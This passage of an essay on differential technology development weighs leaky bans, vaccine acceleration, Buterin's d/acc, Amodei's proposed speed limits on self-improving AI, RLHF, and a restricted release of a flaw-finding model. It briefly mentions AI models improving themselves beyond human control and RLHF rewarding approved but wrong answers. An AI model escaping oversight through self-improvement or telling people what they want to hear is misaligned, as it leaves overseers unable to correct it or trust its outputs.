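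Nielsen finds nuclear power the most instructive case. No worldwide law forbids it, but he thinks opponents made certain types of reactor so expensive to develop that nobody developed them. A defender of Bostrom could reply that these reactors therefore lacked "large commercial potential", but Nielsen answers that public opinion can change a technology's commercial potential. Regulators, insurers and local opponents can all make an invention less profitable without banning it.

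Nielsen also objects that Bostrom dismissed imperfect bans too quickly. The locks on Nielsen's house would not stop a determined burglar, but he still benefits from having them. Bostrom would presumably reply that a burglary is survivable, while a single release of self-copying machines might not be. But an imperfect ban can reduce the risk of disaster even if every breach is fatal. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 2 percent chance each year that someone uses a dangerous technology to kill everyone, and that a ban stops three attempts out of four. The yearly risk falls to 0.5 percent, and the risk over ten years falls from 18 percent to 5 percent.

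Over a century, however, the same leaky ban leaves a 39 percent chance of disaster. Bostrom was therefore right that people cannot rely on a leaky ban forever, but it may still be well worth having until something better is ready, as Nielsen argues.

### What it takes to bring a defence forward

People often leave useful inventions undeveloped. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace notes that about 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illness at the time. Lack of attention and money delayed penicillin by eleven years, and other protective technologies may be delayed for the same reasons.

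Operation Warp Speed was the American government's attempt in 2020 to get a COVID-19 vaccine quickly. It began in May with about $10 billion, and its budget had grown to roughly $18 billion by October. Drug companies normally finish one stage of testing before they pay for the next, and build large factories only once they know a vaccine works. Warp Speed removed most of the financial reasons for waiting:

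- It backed six vaccines that used three different technologies, so that one failure would not sink the programme.
- Companies overlapped the stages of testing, though they still ran trials with tens of thousands of volunteers.
- Factories made doses while the trials were under way, and the government accepted that it might have to throw them away.
- The government ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work.

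Regulators authorized the first two vaccines in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Earlier vaccines had usually taken around ten years, and the fastest, against mumps, took about four. Warp Speed explains only part of the difference. Scientists had already spent years on the underlying technology and on related viruses. Moderna began testing its vaccine on people two months before the programme existed, and Pfizer accepted a $1.95 billion order but no American money for development. The programme most clearly saved time in production. Millions of doses were ready to ship within days of approval, when companies would normally have just begun increasing output, so the programme probably saved months rather than years.

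Donors used a slower method against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. American children had a vaccine from 2000, but manufacturers had little reason to build factories for countries that could not pay much. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion through an *advance market commitment*, a promise to buy a product that meets a set standard. Manufacturers received an extra payment on their early doses, and in return had to keep supplying poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose.

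The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, report that the pneumococcal vaccine reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. To estimate the time saved, they compared it with the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the rest of the world almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. The comparison is reasonable, but it covers only two vaccines, which may have differed in other ways. It also doesn't show whether such commitments can lead to new inventions, because companies were already well advanced in developing the vaccines that this one bought.

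Both programmes dealt with diseases that were already killing people. Companies knew which disease they had to stop, and could test their products on volunteers who might otherwise catch it. Nobody can run such a trial against a virus that does not exist yet. Governments can still pay in advance for general defences, such as better masks, air filters and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. They can also pay for several candidates at once, as Warp Speed did.

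### Why both levers matter

Governments can speed up the defence or delay the danger, and a year gained either way shortens the period of vulnerability by the same amount. At the 2 percent yearly risk used above, cutting the period from ten years to four reduces the chance of disaster from about 18 percent to about 8 percent.

A leaky ban helps in another way, by lowering the yearly risk during the period.

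| Yearly risk | Ten-year period | Four-year period |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 8% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 2% |

If a year gained by delaying the dangerous technology is worth the same as a year gained by speeding up the defence, governments should choose whichever costs less. At first that will usually be speeding up the defence, as Warp Speed needed only one government. But further acceleration eventually costs more, because trials take months even when they overlap and the factories are ready, and some defences need knowledge that people can get only from the dangerous technology. The first few years of delay may therefore cost less than the last few years of acceleration, though delay has limits too, as the Soviet programme and the Shenzhen prototype suggest.

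Speeding up protective technology and slowing down dangerous technology can also fail for different reasons. A vaccine may still not work after heavy government spending, and good science can't guarantee that a treaty will hold. Relying on only one approach leaves no fallback if it fails.

### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has built a philosophy mostly around the first lever. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) responded to "effective accelerationists", or e/acc, who want technology as a whole to advance as fast as possible. He called his alternative *d/acc*, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. He traced the core idea to writing on differential technology development, and added that protective technologies should also spread power rather than concentrate it.

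Buterin thinks a world where defence is easy is freer as well as safer. Switzerland could leave so much power to its cantons and its voters partly because mountains made it hard to invade. A society with fast vaccines and clean indoor air has less need for lockdowns, and one with secure computers has less need to spy on everybody to catch hackers. Bostrom, by contrast, wanted in 2002 to speed up surveillance because it would make bans easier to enforce.

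Buterin was very reluctant to slow anything down. He pointed to the enormous rise in life expectancy over the last century, in which even the world wars were only dips, and worried that slowing one field would hold back others. But when he asked his followers on three platforms whether they would rather give one group a monopoly on a technology too dangerous to let everyone use or delay it for ten years, they overwhelmingly chose delay every time. His followers are not a random sample, but their answers suggest that people might oppose plans like Drexler's, in which a "leading force" controls the first assemblers.

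Buterin cites the ozone layer, urban smog and solar power as evidence that people can steer technology. Each improved because people deliberately worked on it, often after one generation of technology had caused a problem that the next could fix. These are good examples of steering, but people lived with smog for generations before they cleaned it up, and an existential danger might not allow a second generation of technology. *reply to vitalik on d acc*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the related objection that when intelligence is increasing very quickly, a small lead might bring a huge advantage in attack, and defenders might not keep up at every stage.

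A year later, in *d/acc* (2025), Buterin wrote that the objection he found most compelling came from people who worry about AI safety. They argue that better masks and safer software are a fine plan if strong AI is fifty years away, but if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there won't be time to build these defences, so people also have to slow the development of dangerous AI. Buterin admitted that his first essay had offered no specific strategy for doing this beyond "vague appeals" not to build risky forms of superintelligence.

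He was wary of most regulation. California had considered a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained an excellent model for about $6 million. He also thought that armed forces were the most likely to cause a disaster, and that governments would exempt them from any rules. He preferred liability, mainly for the users of AI, but also for the companies that build it or offer it as a service. He suggested extending liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over, which would speed up defence by giving them a strong reason to secure their systems.

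If that was not enough, Buterin wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would contain a component that stopped them from running unless three international bodies all signed a weekly message. The signatures would apply to every chip at once, so no one could secretly exempt a favored user. The system would barely affect developers before an emergency.

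That is a far more drastic restraint than the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 open letter, though it may never be used. It fits the arithmetic well, because it saves the delay for the years when the yearly risk is highest. But it depends on installing the components in nearly all industrial chips before the emergency, and on officials recognizing the emergency. It would also give three organizations a switch for most of the world's AI, which conflicts with Buterin's philosophy of decentralization. He reduced this problem by exempting consumer hardware, but did not remove it.

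### An economic case for going faster

Some economic theory supports Buterin's original reluctance. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that speeding up technology in general often lowers the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the short-term risk.

They give two reasons. The first is that a faster society spends less time at each level of technology, including the dangerous ones. If δ(*A*) is the yearly risk at technology level *A*, and *v* is the number of levels people climb each year, the chance of surviving the whole climb is

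exp(−∫ δ(*A*)/*v* d*A*).

Doubling *v* halves the integral, so a ten-year period of vulnerability shrinks to five years and the risk of disaster falls from 18 percent to about 10 percent. A society that stops advancing at a level where the yearly risk stays above zero will eventually suffer a disaster.

The second reason is that people are willing to give up more for safety as they get richer, because an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Risk may therefore rise at first, as dangerous technologies appear, and then fall as society pays to control them, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth would bring the safe, rich period closer.

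This is consistent with the earlier result that moving everything forward or back by ten years leaves the risk unchanged. Shifting both dates by the same amount keeps the gap between them the same, while Aschenbrenner and Trammell compress the whole timetable, which shrinks the gap.

The advantage of going faster depends on whether the yearly risk stays the same. If the danger comes from the act of developing each new technology, doubling the speed roughly doubles the yearly risk. The risk over five years at 4 percent a year is 18 percent, the same as over ten years at 2 percent, so the advantage disappears. If hurrying also makes people more careless, the total risk rises. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that acceleration can raise the total risk if it contributes to danger directly, or if governments fail badly enough at choosing safety measures.

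Both exceptions apply to superintelligence. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that most of its danger lies in the transition, and an arms race is exactly the kind of policy failure that would stop society from spending what it can afford on safety. The model gives a good reason not to stop all technology in the long run, but it is less persuasive about whether to take an extra year to build a particular machine. Aschenbrenner and Trammell's argument also concerns general acceleration, so it leaves room for the better option of speeding up safety alone.

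### Amodei's plan to pace AI

In the autumn of 2026, people building the most advanced AI began calling for slower progress in its capabilities. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough. Companies also had to slow the improvement of AI's capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". This is very nearly Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition of differential intellectual progress, except that Amodei openly calls for capabilities to slow down.

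A second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), followed on 30 November. It outlines a law for the most advanced models based on five principles: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier generally. The government could block training or releases, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

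The most original part is the speed limit, which Amodei intends as a guard against *recursive self-improvement*, in which each AI model helps to build a better one until people no longer understand or control the process. He proposes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which companies could not use a significantly better model to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could lengthen it. Companies could presumably still use the new model for safety research, so the rule would delay one use of a technology without restricting its protective use. Drexler's plan to release assemblers only in restricted forms followed a similar principle.

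Anthropic promised to wait 14 days as an experiment, but it has not adopted the full waiting period. It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said the delay had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems. This is some evidence that a company can use extra time well, though it comes from the company itself and doesn't show how serious the problems were.

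Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. If AI needs six more generations to pass beyond human control, waiting 14 days for each adds 84 days in total. He considers even this generous, because it assumes no other progress during the waits. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months over the same six generations.

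A waiting period does slow companies more as progress speeds up. If a company takes six months to build each new model, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 8 percent. If AI help cuts the work to one month, the same wait lengthens it by nearly half, and a 90-day wait makes it four times as long. The rule therefore slows companies little today and most in the situation Amodei fears. That situation may be getting closer, since the testing organization METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. But if people need a certain amount of time to test a model and respond to what they find, the relevant figure is Häggström's 84 days, which is short.

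Häggström also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait alone. He argues that someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever competitors do. Amodei answers that only a law can make everybody comply. The calculation about failed delays applies here. If Anthropic waited and a less careful company took the lead, the delay might do more harm than good, but a wait that competitors matched, or that barely changed competitors' position, would be worthwhile. Neither man estimates which is more likely.

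Critics of the industry distrust the source of these proposals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to the September essay, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares. The November plan partly meets this objection because it calls for laws, outside auditors and a public agency with power over the companies.

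David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies write to keep out small ones. He argued that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs but firms making many small custom models could not. This would be a serious objection to a law that covered every model, but it is a weaker one to the waiting period, which applies only to models well ahead of the existing frontier, and few small firms build those.

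In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), published two days before the November essay, Buterin criticizes a strategy close to Amodei's, which the blogger Scott Alexander defends. Under this plan, careful companies would race to gain as large a lead as possible, pause together when AI became dangerous, and use the lead to work on safety. Buterin thinks this is in practice the same as a crude bid for national dominance, because in both cases people who believe they are the good side accelerate to beat the bad side. If all sides reason this way, they will all race. Bostrom's advice to favour "countries we identify as responsible" has the same weakness.

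Amodei denies wanting to rush, and says his strategy is to set an example other companies feel pressure to follow. But he admits that the example works better if Anthropic is in front. He also admits that being in front speeds up the whole field, so a company using this strategy to slow the technology first has to help speed it up.

American politicians have so far shown little interest in settling the matter. In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence in Washington". The leading companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House later that month. By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement, so each company could still decide how long any delay would last.

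## Can anyone tell in advance which technologies protect?

Even if governments can change the order in which technologies arrive, they still have to decide which should come first. Bostrom's proposal assumes that someone can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones years before anyone uses them. Within twelve years, Bostrom himself moved superintelligence from the technologies he wanted to speed up to those he wanted to slow down. Nielsen wonders whether such opinions simply follow public attention. In 2002, more people publicly worried about nanotechnology than about superintelligence, and by 2024 the reverse was true.

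### Nielsen's objection to the definition

Nielsen found that well-informed people often disagree about whether a technology protects or threatens, and that both sides tend to think the answer is obvious.

One of his examples is President Reagan's planned missile shield, which could have made a nuclear attack more likely even though it sounds purely defensive. Peace between the nuclear powers depended partly on each side knowing that the other could retaliate. A country with a good shield has less to fear from retaliation, so striking first is less risky for it, and a nervous rival might act rashly.

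*Brain-computer interfaces* connect a person's brain directly to a computer. Some people think they would help humans keep up with very capable AI. Others expect companies or governments to use them to influence or even dominate their users.

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for instance by releasing particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Many people see it as a possible remedy for global warming, but the climate scientist Alan Robock warns that it could disrupt the Indian monsoon and threaten the food supply of a large part of humanity. Nielsen says that Bostrom treated geoengineering as obviously offensive. That goes a little too far, because the advice Nielsen quotes from Bostrom's 2019 paper covers only forms that would let "random individuals" drastically change the climate, not a scheme that needed dozens of governments to cooperate.

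Some of these disputes shrink once people name a particular version of the technology. Drexler tried this with missile defence, imagining an automatic system that could not tell one side's missiles from the other's. Nielsen thinks the effect of brain-computer interfaces will depend on choices such as who owns them, how secure they are and whether open-source versions exist. But good design does not settle everything. Whether a missile shield makes war more likely depends on what the other side's generals believe about it, which engineers can't control.

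Nielsen accepts that some cases are clear, such as flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft. But these technologies already exist, while Bostrom's idea is supposed to guide decisions about the long-run effects of new ones. Funders have started to spend money on the idea, and Nielsen worries that they could cause more problems than they solve. He doesn't recommend dropping it, but he wants independent people with different backgrounds to judge each line of work and to keep judging it as things change. He also suggests studying which past technologies had surprising consequences.

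### Surveillance

Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies to promote included surveillance, because it would make dangerous work harder to hide. Nielsen found this fascinating, since so many people see surveillance as a tool of tyranny. He expects surveillance to increase risk by default. He has discussed looking for a "provably beneficial" kind, but calls the idea speculative.

There is an existential risk on both sides here, because a worldwide dictatorship that never ended would meet Bostrom's own definition. To take made-up numbers, say that monitoring cuts the chance of someone secretly building a weapon that kills everyone from 10 percent to 6 percent, but adds a chance *x* of permanent tyranny. Monitoring is then the safer policy only if

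0.94 × (1 − *x*) > 0.90,

which requires *x* to be below about 4.3 percent. Two people could agree on everything the cameras can do and still disagree about whether to install them, because *x* depends on politics. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that surveillance may prevent harm in a world where many people have access to advanced AI, but leaves the conditions under which it could work as an open question.

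### Who does the judging

Nielsen also objects that the approach favours technologists over everyone else. Bostrom called a development "neutral" if it helped attack and defence equally, but he was thinking about rival countries. Nielsen argues that within a country, such developments still move power towards the people who build and understand technology. He thinks the approach assumes that "the cure for technology is more technology", which makes its supporters quite similar to people who want almost unrestricted progress. Many other people have little say, and experience technology as something that others do to them.

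This is less true of the half of the proposal that calls for delay. But the other half attracts more enthusiasm. Sandberg thinks it deserves more investigation and may be easier to win political support for, because researchers resist cuts to their field and get excited about new grants. That is a good practical reason to prefer it, but also a reason for suspicion, since the experts who call a technology protective may be the ones who would receive the money.

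Businesses are tempted to do the opposite and call a competitor's product dangerous. Canada prohibited margarine for most of the period from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for the ban. Nielsen's request for judges from varied backgrounds makes sense in both situations.

### Protection against what?

*Differential technology development*, a 2022 paper by Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and three colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere, including Sandberg, gives the fullest answer to the problem of definition, and it predates Nielsen's critique. It proposes changing the relative timing of technologies to use "risk-reducing interactions" between them. On this view, a technology is protective only in relation to another technology whose risk it reduces. It can reduce that risk in three ways, which Sandberg's later chapter explains.

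| Class | How it reduces the risk | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Changes the risky technology | Carbon capture at power stations, coded locks on nuclear weapons |
| Defensive technology | Reduces the harm without changing the risky technology | Seat belts, airbags |
| Substitute technology | Provides the same benefit with less risk | Solar power in place of coal |

The classes overlap (an airbag is arguably part of the car), but putting an airbag in the wrong row does a funder no harm. The table is most useful for suggesting options. For example, some researchers want to protect wild animals with self-spreading vaccines carried by a live virus. A funder who finds that too risky could look for a safeguard built into the virus, a defence against it, or a way to deliver the vaccine without a live virus.

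People do not always use the safety technologies they have. American officials began to require coded locks on nuclear weapons in the 1960s, but many officers resented them and installation lagged for years. Sandberg cites a report that the military may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

In their preprint on differential technology development, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues also saw merit in a broader definition that counts methods and institutions as technologies. A better inspection agency would then qualify as a protective invention, which would partly answer the complaint that only technologists benefit.

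The focus on interactions helps with some of Nielsen's examples. A small missile shield protects people against a single missile launched by accident, however it affects the balance between superpowers. A funder who names the risk first can at least say what the technology is supposed to do. But if the risk is nuclear war in general, it is still hard to tell whether the shield protects people, because it could make war less deadly but more likely.

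Claims for the idea became more modest over time. The 2022 version called it a "principle". By December 2023, Sandberg and his co-authors were describing it as one lens for finding ways to reduce a specific risk, and said people should then weigh those options more broadly. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), replaced the name.

Considering risks one at a time can make defence look more reliable than it is if any one of them could be fatal. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because it would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. If there were five independent threats and a defence had a 90 percent chance of working against each, the chance of it working against all five would be only 59 percent.

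### When foresight works

People have badly misjudged the effects of inventions. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he answered that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how surfaces reflect radar waves. Military censors saw nothing important in his work and let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design stealth aircraft.

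Sandberg thinks prediction is easier in three situations. The first is when the danger comes from the feature that defines the technology. Physicists could tell long before 1945 that a nuclear bomb would be far more destructive than an ordinary one, because nuclear reactions release much more energy than chemical ones. The second is when a technology improves in small steps, so that people can extrapolate from what it already does. The third is when a technology spreads slowly enough for people to see the harm and respond, as they did with cars.

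A protective technology is also easier to recognize if it acts directly on the problem and if people agree on how to tell whether it worked. For example, a large quantum computer could break much of the encryption people use today, so mathematicians are designing new forms that it should not be able to break. People can tell that this would help without guessing how society will react. Brain-computer interfaces are harder to judge because their effects are indirect and people disagree about what a good result would be.

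When funders remain unsure, Sandberg also advises having many of them, since a protective project needs only one sponsor. If ten funders each have a 30 percent chance of recognizing a good project, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97 percent.

Having many funders makes it less likely that a good idea will go unsupported, but it doesn't help anyone tell which ideas are good. It helps bad projects that look protective just as much. If each of the ten funders has a 10 percent chance of mistaking a dangerous project for a useful one, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will fund it. Sandberg recognizes this danger and recommends that people pool their information before taking a risky step.

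### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described a more general difficulty. While a technology is young, people can still steer it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). This is because companies have built factories, customers rely on the product, and both have reasons to resist.

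This is awkward for Bostrom, because delay works best early, when the evidence is weakest. Speeding up a protective technology can still help much later. Sandbrink and his co-authors wrote in their 2022 abstract that their approach may be useful even after a harmful technology has spread widely, and their main example is low-emission energy. According to Sandberg, the price of solar modules falls by about 20 percent each time the total number shipped doubles, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90 percent. Engineers were able to start lowering the price long after coal had become dominant, but a late remedy is useful only if the harm builds up slowly.

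Collingridge thought nuclear power was the strongest example of the dilemma. Many people in the 1970s expected it to cause a catastrophe, but the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that they were wrong. The Chernobyl accident killed roughly 35 people in the short term, and researchers project about 4,000 early deaths from cancer. Coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 Americans in 2010 alone. People who opposed nuclear power as dangerous may therefore have held back a safer substitute for coal.

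That comparison leaves out weapons, though. Bostrom noted that people could in principle use nuclear technology only for peaceful reactors, but that in practice it is very hard to stop them from also building bombs. Half a century of experience has shown how safe the reactors are, but people can still reasonably disagree about whether having them makes the world safer.

According to the article, governments have best managed risks from familiar causes, such as a known pollutant from a new kind of factory; from systems with many built-in precautions, such as airliners; and from research rather than products in general use. They have struggled when the cause was new, when the harm depended on how people reacted, or when the technology was a loosely defined ability with many uses. Advanced AI seems to have all three of these features.

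Collingridge advised keeping options open and choosing technologies that are easy to change, so that a wrong guess does less harm. For example, many small power stations leave more room to change course than a few enormous ones. This advice is sensible for electricity but works badly for laboratories that handle deadly viruses, because many small laboratories would be harder to inspect than a few large ones, and a single accident might start a pandemic.

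### Training from human feedback

Sandberg considers AI a fairly clear case for differential development, because researchers should find ways to make powerful systems safe before anyone builds them. But researchers still disagree about one of the best-known pieces of safety work, years after its results became public.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of outputs from a model and say which is better. A second model learns from these choices to give each output a score, so that the chance of a person preferring A to B is

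1 / (1 + exp(*r*_B − *r*_A)),

where *r*_A and *r*_B are the scores. The developers then train the first model to produce outputs that score highly.

Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. Safety was an important motive, because it is very hard to write down exactly what a good backflip is, let alone what people value. With this method, people only have to recognize what they want when they see it.

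The method was also very good for business. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train language models to follow instructions, and people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to those of a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 without this training. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained in a similar way, appeared that November and became one of the fastest-growing consumer products ever, and other companies hurried to compete.

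Critics conclude that safety researchers helped to start a race. Nielsen, like many others, has argued that some safety work has plausibly brought superintelligence closer and may have done harm overall. AI companies often reply that they have to build better systems to learn how to align them with human aims. Nielsen agrees that this may help them align their own systems, but the same progress helps other people build powerful systems that nobody has aligned, and he thinks this could be the larger danger.

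Christiano defended the work in January 2023. He thought human feedback had not yet made much difference to profits, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also thought other people would have developed the method anyway as it became more valuable. Holding it back might have led people to underestimate AI for a while, then realize its abilities suddenly and have less time to adapt. He saw the method as a foundation for others that might work on harder problems, where people can't judge an answer without help from another AI.

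OpenAI's results give some support to each side. People preferred the full-sized model trained with human feedback to ordinary GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time, and to GPT-3 with a few good examples in its prompt 71 percent of the time. Adding examples therefore closed part of the gap, as Christiano's argument would suggest, but the feedback still made a large difference.

The argument about overhang is weaker. It resembles the case for advancing a dangerous technology before it becomes powerful, which Bostrom had criticized because it could justify almost any speed. Christiano's claim that others would have developed the method is more convincing, since the commercial reward was so large. But if that is true, most of the safety benefit would have come anyway.

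The method improved safety only if it brought adequate control forward by more than it brought dangerous AI forward. If it hastened control by two years and dangerous AI by one, for example, it was worth having. Nobody has measured either effect. The method clearly made models more polite and useful, but its effect on sales is easier to see than its effect on the control of a superintelligence. It rewards answers that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of wrong answers.

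### Early access for defenders

AI that finds flaws in software is a purer example of a *dual-use* technology, one that can both protect and harm, because it can help programmers repair flaws and criminals exploit them. Putting it on one of Bostrom's lists is therefore not much use, but somebody can still decide who gets it first.

Anthropic made such a decision on 7 April 2026, when it gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, instead of releasing it to the public. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* names Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services among the organizations and says the model found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. According to Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and other companies would soon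 have equally capable ones. Anthropic aimed to make important software safer before then. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the developer Willison (2026) thought the restriction was justified.

Within about a month, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier using an older model. Businesses used a weaker, publicly available model to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code.

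Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Outside experts and Anthropic checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated serious in this software. They confirmed that about 91 percent were real, but only 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated. By late May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

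In October Anthropic gave more security teams access after vetting them. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws by then. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* describes a new system with three levels of access, but reports that experts said repair was still the bottleneck.

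Estimates of how many flaws people have repaired vary widely. The security company VulnCheck published a critical count on 9 November in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Three weeks later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave more favourable figures from Anthropic.

| Source | What it counted | Fixed | Share |
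|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May | 530 serious flaws reported to open-source maintainers | 75 | 14% |
| VulnCheck, 9 November | 37,966 findings reported by Anthropic | 217 | 0.6% |
| EconoTimes, 30 November | 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects | 629 | 12% |

These sources counted different things, so the shares are not directly comparable. VulnCheck's total includes about 1,650 duplicates and more than 400 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn, and most of the rest were not yet public. Anthropic had warned in May that it probably missed some fixes, because maintainers don't always announce them. But even on the most favourable count, maintainers had fixed only about one flaw in seven. VulnCheck also reports that Anthropic listed nearly 12,000 new findings after September and only 15 new fixes.

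Finding flaws faster may not help much if defenders can't repair them as quickly. If defenders find 1,000 flaws a month and repair 100, then after a seven-month head start they have repaired 700 and have 6,300 left. Doubling the rate of repair would raise the number repaired to 1,400, but finding flaws twice as fast would not change it. In this case the protective technology is whatever helps maintainers write, test and install repairs, and the flaw-finding model protects people only to the extent that maintainers can repair the flaws it finds.

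Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws, starting in January 2027. The usual practice has been to wait 90 days before publishing an unfixed flaw. A shorter wait pressures maintainers to act, but it also gives them less time to fix the flaw before attackers can read about it.

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers used either cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, and combined them with software that security professionals had built to test their own defences. The restriction on one company's model therefore did not stop attackers from using AI, though it may have kept a stronger model from them for a time. No one can say how many attacks there would have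 been without the restriction.

The agency said that AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that none of the weaknesses involved were new. According to Martin, its message was that AI had not made established security practices obsolete, but had left organizations that neglected the basics with less room for error. The basics include installing updates promptly and requiring more than a password to log in. Anthropic had also recommended these steps in May, while admitting that the advice was not new. Many of the victims may have needed to use existing defences more than they needed new ones.
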